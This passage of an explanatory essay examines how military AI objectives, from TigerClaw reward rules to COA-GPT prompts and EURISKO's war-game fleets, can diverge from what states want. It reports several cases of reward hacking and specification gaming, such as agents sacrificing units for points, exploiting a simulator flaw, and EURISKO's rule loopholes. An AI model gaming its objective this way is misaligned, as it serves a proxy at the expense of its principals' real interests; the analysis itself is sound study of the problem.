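# Military AI built to win wars and force surrender, and how its objectives can diverge from its makers' interests

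## What a military AI system is asked to do, and for whom

Military AI is AI that armed forces build or buy for their own work. Much of it is office software. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission that the Dutch government launched in 2023, lists tools that match recruits to jobs, audit accounts and predict when equipment will wear out, alongside the more familiar drones and missile defences. A smaller group are military agents, AI systems that choose actions, or recommend them to a commander, in pursuit of a military objective.

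An objective is whatever people build, train or tell a system to achieve. A country wants its armed forces to keep it secure, with losses it can bear and without a worse war in five years. That is hard to write down, and software needs an objective it can calculate, so the system is given a stand-in. Problems arise when the system achieves the stand-in in a way its own side would have refused, and their severity depends first of all on what the system is allowed to decide.

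### Four kinds of system

Weapons that select their own targets get most of the public attention. The US definition of an autonomous weapon from January 2023, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* distinguishes the two by whether the weapon or the operator judges what to target. It notes that this distinction is unclear in practice because nobody outside the Pentagon knows quite how it interprets "target group", which could in theory include a formation that a drone's computer vision recognises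 on its own.

GC REAIM's examples of existing weapons of this kind include Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area until it detects a radar and then destroys it, and Russia's V2U drone, which can still target after it loses contact with its operator. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, when or where. It adds that many military drones are not autonomous, that some autonomous weapons use no AI, and that public information often doesn't show how involved a human was in a given attack. That uncertainty limits what anyone can conclude from the growing reports of testing and deployment that campaigners cite in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

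Automated defences, which shoot down incoming threats, have existed for decades. In the late 1950s, the US air-defence network SAGE turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences were in range, and the operators then gave the order to fire (CNAS, 2021). Close-in weapon systems, the guns that guard warships against missiles, can detect targets and fire without that order. GC REAIM counts more than 40 states that have deployed them since the 1980s. Many of these defences meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, but they form a separate category because their task is narrow and leaves little time for a human decision.

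US policy has also treated them separately. The edition of the directive that the Department of Defense replaced in 2023 let human-supervised weapons select targets other than people to stop time-critical attacks or "saturation" attacks (more incoming weapons at once than a crew can handle) on manned bases and vehicles. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 edition also exempts some weapons that defend unmanned vehicles from senior review, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment.

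Planning and decision-support systems sort information, rank threats and propose what to do, but they don't fire weapons. NATO has bought one, the Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project aims to give military planners "AI-assisted planning capabilities", according to *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an article from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares. The article distinguishes present use, in which AI filters intelligence and suggests courses of action, from a possible later stage in which systems anticipate the enemy and devise strategies while humans only give final approval. In one sense these systems have the widest reach of the four, because a planning system can shape what a whole force does for a month, while a gun turret picks which drone to shoot. The officer who approves a plan may be choosing among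 options that software drew up.

Cyber agents work inside computer networks. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, define a full-blown military cyber agent as a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and executes cyber operations. As of June 2025, they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one, but this is weak evidence that none existed, because states rarely announce their cyber weapons. Defensive work is more visible. GC REAIM lists British agents, still in development, meant to detect attacks on military platforms, respond to them and recover from them without help.

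### Three objectives, and a chain of people

Three objectives recur across these systems: to win, to force the enemy to surrender, and to protect one's own side. Protection is the clearest purpose of the systems already in use, and it is almost the only purpose of a ship's close-in gun.

Winning appears more loosely as a goal that planning software should help achieve. Alex Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, one of the Thunderforge contractors, wrote in *The Economist* that AI agents would take armies "from first strike to decisive victory" before weaker opponents understood what was happening. This is a supplier's ambition rather than a specification, but it resembles the far more capable military AI that Turchin and Denkenberger imagine in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, where strategic planning for victory comes first among the system's functions.

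Forcing surrender differs from the other tasks because the result depends on the enemy's decision. No system in GC REAIM's catalogue has it as a task. The commission classes decisions to start or end hostilities as "strategy", which is the responsibility of civilian leaders, and in September 2025 it found no sign of a fielded AI system in regular use for such decisions. Forcing surrender is therefore mostly an objective for future systems, although a planning tool that recommends ways to break an enemy's resistance already comes close to it.

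Many people shape a military AI system's objectives. According to GC REAIM, policymakers set the strategic direction and acquisition bodies buy the system. Scientists and developers design, build and maintain it, commanders turn priorities into requirements for a mission, and operators use the system and report how it performs. Legal advisers work at every stage. Any of these people or bodies may be a principal, meaning someone on whose behalf the system should act. The creators are only the developers who build the system and the state that commissions it.

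The objective changes a little at each step from the government to the operator. Suppose a government wants a safe border. The contract specifies a percentage of hostile drones to intercept, the commander wants one airfield intact until Friday, and the operator picks a sector of sky and a confidence threshold. The system can follow the operator's settings exactly and still fail to protect the airfield.

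### Strong and weak binding

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of what they really want. For instance, the number of enemy units destroyed is a proxy for security. Proxies are unavoidable, and many work well, but they differ in how closely they tie the system to its creators' interests.

A lieutenant ordered to keep a supply road open tonight knows without being told that the purpose is to get fuel to a forward base. The same order might be given to a military agent that directs drones, artillery and lorries, and whose software scores each plan by the number of hours, out of ten, in which nobody reports an attack on the road. The figures below are invented.

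| Plan | Score: quiet hours out of 10 | What the creators get |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol the road and escort the lorries | 8 | Fuel arrives, at some risk to the escorts |
| Hold every lorry at the depot | 10 | A quiet road and a base without fuel |
| Shell any vehicle that approaches | 10 | Dead farmers and a hostile district |

The plan that everybody wanted gets the lowest score. More generally, let R be the score the system gives a plan, and let U be how much the plan's outcome is worth to the creators. An objective is strongly bound if, among the plans the system can find and carry out, those with higher R almost always have higher U. It is weakly bound if some of those plans have high R and low U, and nothing reliably keeps the system from choosing them.

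Agreement between R and U on ordinary plans proves little, because a system that searches for the highest score concentrates on the top-scoring plans, which is where the odd ones are. Under this definition, binding depends on the combination of objective, abilities and limits (restrictions on where, when, against what and by which means a system may act), not on the objective's wording alone. Removing the artillery eliminates the third plan, while giving the agent control of the civilian telephone network creates a fourth, because an attack that nobody can report does not count against the score.

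We also have to specify whose U we mean. The state and the developer would both reject an empty fuel tank at the front, so a single U is enough for the road order. When their interests differ, the definition has to be applied to each separately.

### Where the score comes from

Engineers write the scoring rules for some systems by hand. Other systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a training program adjusts it towards those that bring more reward. For example, a simulated interceptor flies thousands of approaches, and the program makes the actions that led to hits more likely. The reward function is the rule that turns events in training into points, such as ten points for each drone shot down and minus fifty for each hit on the base.

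The clearest formal account of how a sensible reward function goes bad comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from the way designers actually work. A designer pictures some normal pattern of behaviour, which the paper calls the base policy (a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation), and picks a measure that tracks the real goal under that behaviour. In the letters used above, which differ from the paper's own, R is a reasonable proxy if R and U correlate positively over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy π₀. Write V(π) for the average U that a policy π earns over time, with later steps counting for less. Reward hacking has occurred when optimising R produces a policy π* with

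V(π*) < V(π₀).

The creators would have done better by leaving things as they were. That alternative also provides a usable baseline for "low U". For the supply road, the baseline is whatever the lieutenant would have done.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in four realistic settings: traffic control, pandemic measures, blood-glucose regulation and the training of language models on human feedback. In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The real goal is to keep total commuting time down, and the proxy is average speed. With human-like driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. When reinforcement learning maximized average speed, this correlation broke down and commuting time became worse than before. The same pattern appeared in all four settings. None of them was military, and simulated traffic is very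 different from war, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject matter.

The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty for straying from the base policy. Straying is measured by how often the system ends up in each situation and what it does there. With the right penalty, the trained systems beat the base policy on the real goal. An armed force might find this hard to accept, since it may want the system for moves its officers would not have made.

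Reward hacking is a form of specification gaming, which means satisfying an objective as written but in a way its designers did not want. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that is ordered to reduce enemy presence, as measured by the sound of gunfire, and ends up attacking building sites and fireworks.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, in which the system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but departs from it in new conditions. For example, if the fuel depot was on a hilltop in every training exercise, a defensive drone may learn to guard hilltops instead of the depot, and continue to guard them with great skill after the depot has moved to the valley. In this case, the drone learned the wrong goal even though the reward function was correct.

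### Incapable, or capable of the wrong thing

Many military AI failures don't involve a wrong goal. A system that shoots at a tractor because it looks like a tank has the right goal but misidentifies the target. GC REAIM uses the word "brittleness" for models that do badly on inputs unlike their training data, and Colijn and Podar describe how a model becomes less accurate as conditions in a war change, for example when soldiers change their uniforms.

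One way to tell incapacity from a wrong goal is to ask whether more skill would fix the failure. Better cameras and newer training pictures would save the tractor, but a better planner given the quiet-road score would only find the trick with the depot sooner. The records also help. If R fell along with U, the system was probably not up to the job, and if R rose while U fell, the objective is at fault. Goal misgeneralisation complicates this test, because the drone on the empty hilltop scores badly on R too. In that case, the sign of a wrong goal is competent, consistent behaviour in pursuit of something nobody asked for.

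From outside, a single incident can look the same whether a system learned the wrong goal or misidentified what it saw. Colijn and Podar illustrate goal misgeneralisation with a surveillance drone that starts following aid convoys as suspicious movements. The drone may have learned the wrong goal, but their description would also fit one that had simply misidentified the convoys. The difference matters for the repair, since new training data would correct the misidentification but could leave a wrong goal in place.

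A system's lack of ability can also hide weak binding. A planner with limited ability does not find the option of holding the lorries back, so it passes its tests, and the flaw in the score shows up only after an upgrade. Claims about far more capable systems therefore need different evidence from claims about systems in use. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* likewise sorts dangers by the power of the AI involved. For close-in guns, loitering munitions and today's planning tools, the main worries anyone can document are misidentification, brittleness and officers who approve what they have not understood. The idea of an agent that runs a campaign and finds a ruinous way to win it rests on reasoning from definitions like the one above, and on experiments in simulations and games.

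## How a military objective is written into a system

An order passes through several people before software can act on it. The last is usually an engineer, who turns it into an objective. The engineer can write a reward function, which gives points for events in a simulated battle, or put the order in ordinary language and give it to a language model, software trained on large amounts of text that can follow instructions and draft plans. US Army researchers have tried both methods on the same battle, so we can compare which parts of the order each one preserves.

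### From an order to four rules

Army experts at the Captain's Career Course in Fort Moore, Georgia, wrote the TigerClaw battle scenario. A Blue armoured force has to attack across a dry riverbed with few crossing points, defeat the Red force on the far side and seize a location called Objective Lion. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) explains that Blue's attack is only a supporting effort, meant to open the way for a larger force that will move up through Blue's positions.

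In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues rebuilt TigerClaw inside StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. They tried reinforcement learning because planning programs since the 1990s had needed a rigid description of the problem, which engineers had to rework by hand whenever a new weapon or tactic appeared. In the rebuilt game, siege tanks stand in for Abrams tanks and light vehicles for mechanised infantry. The team took weapon ranges from public material but estimated how much damage each unit could inflict and absorb, aiming for a fight that would challenge both sides.

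StarCraft normally rewards players for the value of their units and buildings. The team replaced that with four rules:

- plus 10 points for crossing the riverbed
- minus 10 for retreating back over it
- plus 10 for each Red unit destroyed
- minus 10 for each Blue unit lost

The 2021 paper leaves open whether the crossing counts once for the whole force or once for each unit. Dabholkar and colleagues give it as 10 points for each unit, and so do Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, so the sums below do the same. If C units cross, B go back, and Blue destroys K Red units and loses L of its own, the score is

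R = 10(C − B + K − L).

Twenty copies of the agent trained in parallel for 8,000 battles against an opponent that followed hand-written rules. Over 100 test battles, the trained agent scored slightly higher than a human player who had fought ten battles, and it lost fewer units.

The follow-ups had less favourable results. *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022) used the same points and about 112,000 battles. Ordinary training produced an agent that lost 13.57 Blue units on average and destroyed 15.02 Red ones. The human demonstrator lost 2.80 and destroyed 17. A second agent practised the end of the demonstrated battle first and worked back towards the beginning as it improved. It lost 2.94 units and destroyed 13.17.

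The training is a more likely cause of the 13 lost units than a careless objective, because on kills and losses alone the ordinary agent earned about 15 points a battle, compared with 102 for the second agent and 142 for the human.

### What the points leave out

Some high-scoring outcomes show faults in the objective itself. The outcomes below are invented, but their scores are calculated as in TigerClaw. In each, Blue has 16 units and Red has 17, and all of Blue's units get across.

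| Outcome | Crossing | Red destroyed | Blue lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 8, lose 5 | 160 | 80 | −50 | 190 |
| Destroy 3, lose none | 160 | 30 | 0 | 190 |
| Destroy 9, lose 5 | 160 | 90 | −50 | 200 |

Few commanders would consider the first two outcomes equal. Their preference would depend on what Red's surviving units could still do and how badly the larger force needed Blue afterwards. The third outcome scores higher than both because of one extra Red unit. If the crossing counted once for the whole force, each total would fall by 150 and the ranking would stay the same.

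Because points are counted by unit, a unit that crosses and then dies gains 10 points and loses 10, ending level with a unit that never left the start line. Sending a unit across can therefore never lower the score, even if it is certain to be destroyed, and each Red unit it destroys adds 10 points. Pulling a damaged unit back over the riverbed also loses 10 points, so rescuing it scores no better than leaving it to die unless it recovers enough to cross again. The retreat penalty has a sensible purpose, since without it a unit could go back and forth and collect 10 points for each crossing.

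Anything the scoring rules don't cover has no effect on the score. Waytowich and colleagues place the Red units in a neutral city, and the score is the same whether Blue spares the city or levels it. With no penalty for fuel use either, the second agent's tanks travelled an average of 2,281 units of map distance, against 597 in the human's battle. The team notes that this could have meant higher fuel use. The researchers write that the score encodes the mission's objectives, including control of certain places, but none of the four rules rewards holding Objective Lion or concerns the larger force waiting to come through.

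The obvious repair is to charge more for losses. Goecks and colleagues report that their agents would sacrifice units whenever that raised the final score, and that the penalty for losses is hard to balance against the other goals. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a unit, if it crosses, will destroy k Red units on average and has a probability q of dying, and that its loss costs p points. Ignoring its effect on the other units, crossing pays when

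10 + 10k > pq.

At p = 10 this holds for practically any unit. If p is 30, a unit with an even chance of survival that would destroy 0.4 Red units on average loses a point by crossing (10 + 4 − 15 = −1), so the best score comes from leaving it on the near bank. If enough units are like this, the attack never happens. Some value of p between 10 and 30 would probably make Blue attack with reasonable care, but that value depends on the terrain, the enemy and how much the larger force needs the crossing, and orders don't usually include it.

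Training also normally gives less weight to points earned later. Goecks and colleagues cite an experiment by Boron and Darken in which this discount led simulated units to follow different principles of war, such as the concentration of force.

Removing a rule can also fail to express what the designers want. On a second map, Blue had to defend Fort Irwin, so Dabholkar and colleagues removed the crossing points to encourage a defensive approach. Blue still earned 10 points for each Red unit it destroyed and none for defending the fort. The trained agent went out and hunted down the Red units.

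Goecks and colleagues also put TigerClaw into OpSim, a military planning simulator, with a different score. Blue loses 1 point for each of its units destroyed and half a point for each one damaged, and gains the same amounts for Red's. It also loses 0.01 points per step for each kilometre a unit still has to go, so leaving a unit 10 kilometres from its goal for ten steps loses as many points as having it destroyed. The agent trained on this score lost 0.4 units a battle on average, whereas a commander program that followed military experts' rules lost about 4. The agent fought only with its most lethal units and kept the vulnerable ones out of contact. The same order had therefore been turned into two objectives that weighted time, ground and damage differently.

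The researchers know that their points don't capture the whole order. They suggest adding terms based on the commander's intent, the short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits, but they don't work out such a term. Ideally, they write, training would lead to behaviour "perceived as reasonable by a military subject matter expert". Their early experiments show that training optimises the objective exactly as the engineers wrote it. One agent exploited a flaw in the simulator that let armoured vehicles cross impassable ground. The researchers add that people often discover such exploits only by studying the agent after training.

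### The same order in words

Goecks and Waytowich gave TigerClaw to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from late 2023. They named the system COA-GPT, after the military term "course of action". One sentence in the prompt gives the mission, which is to move from west to east over several bridges, "destroy all hostile forces" and seize the objective. The prompt also includes a description of the terrain, the type and position of every unit, and excerpts from military doctrine. The researchers allowed two commands, one to advance to a location and fight anything on the way, the other to attack a particular enemy unit. They left the scoring points out of the prompt and used them only to grade the plans afterwards.

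The model drafted plans within seconds and needed no training battles. Over 50 simulated battles, the plans it made from text alone scored higher on average than any of the agents trained on the points. The best version, which also had corrections from a person, came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's mean score. The model evidently already had some general knowledge of battles. The trained agents may also have been poor, since they had to learn what a bridge is for by trial and error.

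A mistake can have different effects in the two routes. In the sample plan in the paper's appendix, an order for an aviation unit carries the infantry unit's number, and another order uses a command missing from the permitted list. If the researchers ran the prompt as printed, these mistakes did no great harm, because the model's plans worked in the game. A training program, by contrast, would have awarded points exactly as a mistyped rule specified.

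This tolerance also means that the instruction leaves a lot to the model. The mission sentence doesn't specify how many Blue units can be lost to make the crossing, or whether a Red unit that flees or gives up still has to be destroyed. The prompt asks for plans that are "acceptable", which it defines as balancing cost and risk against the advantage gained. The reward function expressed that balance as a number, but in the prompt it depends on how the model interprets "acceptable" based on its earlier training.

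Most of that training happened before any commander wrote an instruction. A developer trains a model on text, then adjusts it with examples of good answers and ratings of the model's answers, usually for a product that civilians will use at work. When a commander leaves something out of an instruction, the developer's choices determine how the system handles it.

The objective can therefore change even if the wording stays the same. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) quotes a January 2026 memorandum in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directs the Pentagon's AI office to have the latest models deployed within 30 days of public release. Courtney doubts this is workable at present, because the services routinely take three to six months to approve software for their networks. But if it happens, an instruction that officers tested on one model in March could be running on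 another by May, and the new model may interpret "acceptable" differently.

Blue lost more units under COA-GPT's plans than under those of the other AI systems. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit got a single command at the start and followed it throughout, while the other systems could react. This is plausible, but a model that gave little weight to losses would have produced similar figures. Rerunning the battles with a sentence about tolerable losses in the prompt would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

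The paper also claims that human feedback brought the plans into line with the commander's intent. The feedback was the same two instructions for every plan. The first sent both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second put the scout on one bridge and split most of the rest into two groups to advance on the enemy artillery. The model complied, so it can take detailed correction. The experiment didn't test whether it would have grasped a purpose that nobody had spelled out.

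### Planning agents in late 2026

The planning software now reaching US headquarters seems more like COA-GPT than the StarCraft agents, although most public information about it comes from announcements and suppliers.

The most ambitious project is the Pentagon's Agent Network. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the January 2026 plan was to develop and experiment with agents for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon launched the network on 25 June with three regional commands. The network will analyse operational data and recommend courses of action, starting with decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said human judgment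 would stay at the centre of every targeting decision, and described the network as "warfighting AI at operational scale".

That description was early, since a day after the launch *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) described testing and operational evaluation as still to come. In November, Soldier Systems (2026) reported that Stanley's office had become the Super Intelligence Office and quoted him as saying that it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". His claim is about the office as a whole and doesn't establish that any command plans operations with Agent Network. By May, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the office had clearly rolled out GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial language models, at first Google's Gemini.

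Thunderforge, the planning project in which Scale AI is a contractor, has probably gone further. In January 2026, *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), an article on Scale AI's site, still referred to "the prototype systems of today" and to agents that "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight. By October, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense article, the technology was in use across the US Pacific and European commands. The summary also cites an independent test in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work at least as good. It doesn't identify the organisation that ran the test or give the number of teams, and the article accompanies a Scale AI eBook. Planners probably do use the technology to some extent, but the test figures remain a vendor's claims until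 someone publishes the test.

Palantir supplied the core command-and-control software that Agent Network is built on, according to the Potomac Officers Club. Palantir also sold NATO the Maven Smart System, but the purchase doesn't show which functions officers use or how much of a plan they leave to the software.

Suppliers and officials mostly advertise speed, and are much vaguer about how their systems rank plans. Tadross and Jonker promise decisions backed by "probability-weighted analysis", but the phrase doesn't specify which outcome the probabilities refer to. A system that maximises the chance of taking a hill by Thursday may choose a different plan from one that maximises the chance of taking it with a usable battalion left. TigerClaw's four rules may be crude, but anyone can read them and object to them.

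Cyber agents are already in use. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, described a growing "agent workforce" for securing, defending and attacking networks. A human remained in the loop for all of its work. The command was deciding week by week what the agents could do on their own, so they were not yet the fully autonomous agents that Dubber and Lazar had in mind.

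On China, Project Ploughshares says only that decision support is among the military uses of AI in which both powers invest. It names no Chinese planning agent, and investment does not show that China has fielded one.

### Why intent works among people

A colonel's order to a captain can leave out as much as the sentence in COA-GPT's prompt, and it usually works because the captain already knows much of what it omits. The two officers went through similar schools and use words like "seize" and "secure" in the same way. The captain has heard the briefing, has watched the colonel make other decisions, and can ask over the radio if something is unclear. The captain will also have to answer for the result.

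If Red abandons the far bank of the TigerClaw riverbed during the night, a captain who knows that Blue is there to let a larger force through will secure the crossings, look for mines and report that the way is open. An agent trained on the four rules earns no points for anything beyond the crossing. Dabholkar and colleagues' agent reached a similar situation by fighting. Once most of the Red units were dead, it issued orders to do nothing, which was the right choice according to its score.

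A language model starts out better equipped to use a commander's intent because it has processed a great deal of military writing, and someone could add the purpose to its prompt. COA-GPT's prompt never mentioned the larger force. But adding the purpose would have had no effect once the battle began, because each unit kept to its first command until someone issued a new plan. Intent is meant to guide decisions when the plan no longer fits the situation. A system that could use it would have to detect when that happens and plan again, and it would need the context that a captain picks up informally and that nobody thought to type in.

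Checking whether a system has understood an objective is also harder. Armies often have a subordinate explain the plan back to the commander, and COA-GPT does something similar by explaining why each plan it produces is feasible and acceptable. But a good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a captain with a known record, because the training that teaches the model to plan also teaches it to write convincing explanations.

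Armies also pass intent down level by level. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, built a similarly layered system for combat simulations, with commander, manager and operator agents trained by reinforcement learning, but initial tests showed no improvement in performance. Each level in such a system needs its own score, so designers must decide what to put into the score at every level.

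A designer could add the intent to TigerClaw's score by awarding W points if the larger force gets through. With 16 Blue units and 17 Red ones, the agent can earn at most 330 points under the original rules. If W is 1,000, the passage outweighs everything else, and the agent would still score highly after losing all 16 Blue units to secure it. If W is 20, the agent will give up the passage to destroy three more Red units. No single value of W matches what the colonel meant, which was to open the way unless losses were too heavy, or the larger force went elsewhere, or the city turned out to be full of refugees. The captain knows most of these exceptions without a list, and can recognise one that nobody thought of beforehand.

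## Why winning can diverge from what the state wants

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described war as a continuation of policy by other means. A state fights for a political aim, such as a border, an ally's independence or its own survival, and victory is valuable only as far as it helps achieve that aim. Clausewitz argued that the value of the aim should determine how much a state sacrifices for it and for how long. Once the sacrifice exceeds that value, the state should give up the aim and make peace.

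A military agent whose only objective is to win lacks that last rule. How much this matters depends on the war. In 1991 a US-led coalition fought Iraq for a limited aim, to get its army out of Kuwait, and stopped soon after it succeeded, although it could have gone on destroying Iraqi divisions. In the Second World War the Allies wanted to end the Nazi regime and were prepared to sacrifice far more for it. "Win" is a fairly good proxy for what the state wants in a total war like that one, but it can be a bad one when the aim is limited.

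### Three options, two rankings

Suppose a government has three options in a limited war. The numbers are invented and measure value to the state. Victory is worth 100 and defeat is worth 0. Plan A, a full offensive, wins with probability 0.9 and brings losses of 70. Plan B, a smaller campaign, wins with probability 0.7 and brings losses of 20. The third option is a settlement that ends the war and gives each side part of what it wanted. It is worth 60 and brings losses of 5. The enemy has already offered it, so the example leaves out bargaining.

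The expected net value of each option is:

- Plan A: 0.9 × 100 − 70 = 20
- Plan B: 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50
- Settlement: 60 − 5 = 55

A system that maximises the chance of winning ranks plan A first, plan B second and the settlement last, because a settlement is not a victory. The state prefers the settlement, then plan B, then plan A. Better forecasting would not remove this difference, which can arise even if the system estimates every probability correctly.

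Designers can try to repair the ranking by adding terms to the score.

| What the score counts | Plan A | Plan B | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of victory × 100 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| The same, minus costs | 20 | 50 | −5 |
| Chance of victory × 100, plus the value of a settlement | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| All three | 20 | 50 | 55 |

Subtracting costs moves plan B above plan A, but the settlement stays last because it earns no credit. Crediting the settlement without subtracting costs leaves the original order unchanged. The ranking is correct only when the score does both.

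Even then, plan B and the settlement are only 5 points apart. If the designers overlook 6 of plan B's 20 points of cost, it scores 56 and the system recommends fighting. The system would also recommend fighting if they valued the settlement at 54 instead of 60.

The better plan also depends on how much victory is worth. Plan A costs 50 more than plan B and adds 0.2 to the chance of winning, so it is the better plan if victory is worth more than 250. In a war for survival with no settlement on offer, the plan that scores highest on the simple objective could well be the one the government wants.

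### Costs that are hard to price

An army knows what its tanks cost and can count its dead, although people will disagree about how many deaths a hill is worth. It is harder to measure legitimacy, the willingness of citizens, allies and people in occupied territory to accept what the state does. Colijn and Podar imagine an autonomous weapon that learns to attack bridges and power plants because this cripples the enemy's supplies. The attacks cause a humanitarian crisis and international condemnation. To include that condemnation in the weapon's score, someone would have to estimate whether the state would lose an ally, a trade agreement or nothing much. This is difficult because there are few comparable cases to learn from, and foreign governments may respond for reasons that have little to do with the campaign.

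The risk of a later war is even harder to put a number on. A harsh victory may provoke another war in ten years, but a simulated campaign ends long before that, so a system that trains on simulated campaigns never encounters the result. A government may also prefer not to settle on a number, because its ministers disagree and because a document that values an ally's goodwill at 6 points would embarrass the government if the ally read it. But if the government leaves a consequence out of the objective, the system gives it no weight.

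Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, mentions satisficing, or aiming for enough of something instead of as much as possible, as a partial solution to the dangers of strong optimisation. In the example, the designers could ask for the military plan with the lowest cost among those with at least a 0.65 chance of victory. That rule selects plan B, which is worth 30 points more than plan A and only 5 less than the settlement. The designers need to know only that plan B costs less than plan A, which is easier than estimating either cost. But the rule can't select the settlement, however good its terms, because it considers only military plans.

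Gabriel also distinguishes between an AI system that follows instructions, one that does what its principal intends, and one that serves its principal's interests. A government may intend total victory when that isn't in its country's interest. A system that understood this intent perfectly would still choose plan A.

### EURISKO's fleets

Games offer some evidence of what programs find when they search for ways to win. One of the earliest cases is EURISKO, which designed fleets for the national tournaments of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, described it in *EURISKO* (1983). Each entrant had an imaginary budget of a trillion credits and had to follow more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets, turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, and used those rules to build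 the next fleet. It ran for 1,300 hours. About every 12 hours, Lenat checked the results, deleted rules he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. EURISKO won, and Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40.

Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun, and the organisers' own computer model had favoured a similar design. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships and still had 46 when the enemy had none. The tournament restored the winner's fleet to full strength before the next round, so these losses did not weaken it in later battles. A real admiral who lost more than half a fleet in one battle might be unable to fight another.

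Other features exploited smaller gaps in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left 100 after the first hit. The fleet also included a tiny ship so agile that practically no enemy could hit it. In the final, Lenat's opponent surrendered without fighting after Lenat pointed out that, if he was losing, he could keep only this ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and restart the battle as often as he liked.

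The organisers changed the rules for 1982, including a ban on repairs. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that they announced the final version only about a week before the tournament (*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, 1984). EURISKO won again, with a fleet of mostly fast ships that had no armour. According to Lenat's companion paper, *Nature of Heuristics II*, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One loophole led to a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won in 1983, and he stayed away.

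Lenat writes that most of the program's findings concerned the fine details of the game's rules and that few may apply to real ships. He wanted to win the tournament, so the program served him well. The organisers wanted a contest between plausible fleets and didn't get one. A navy that used the game to choose its ships would have had the same problem as the organisers. Simulators for military planning are more detailed than Traveller, but they also leave things out, and a search for the highest win rate tends to find strategies that exploit those omissions.

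### Head-on attacks in simulated dogfights

The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020 were closer to real military work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had eight teams build software to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the final, says the aim was to build greater trust in autonomy. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, defeated the other seven teams and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

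Heron's agent flew straight at its opponent, fired as it approached and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity, a US news organisation, reported that training rules normally forbid human pilots to come within 500 feet of each other or to face off directly. The rules prevent accidents, and they also make sense in combat because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris.

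We can see how a score might encourage such attacks from the runner-up, a Lockheed Martin agent whose reward function appears in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The simulator itself rewarded only damage to the opponent. While an aircraft kept its nose pointed almost exactly at its opponent, it did damage each second of

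(3000 − d) / 2500,

where d is the distance in feet, between 500 and 3,000. A shot from 500 feet therefore did five times as much damage as one from 2,500. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or flew below 1,000 feet. The paper's description doesn't include collisions or debris among the ways to lose.

The Lockheed team added rewards of its own. It trained three programs to fly the aircraft, and a fourth to choose among them ten times a second. One of the three learned to get behind the opponent, where fighter pilots want to be. The other two were "shooters", and their score can be written as

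R = −(θ / 180)^(4/9) + G − H − D.

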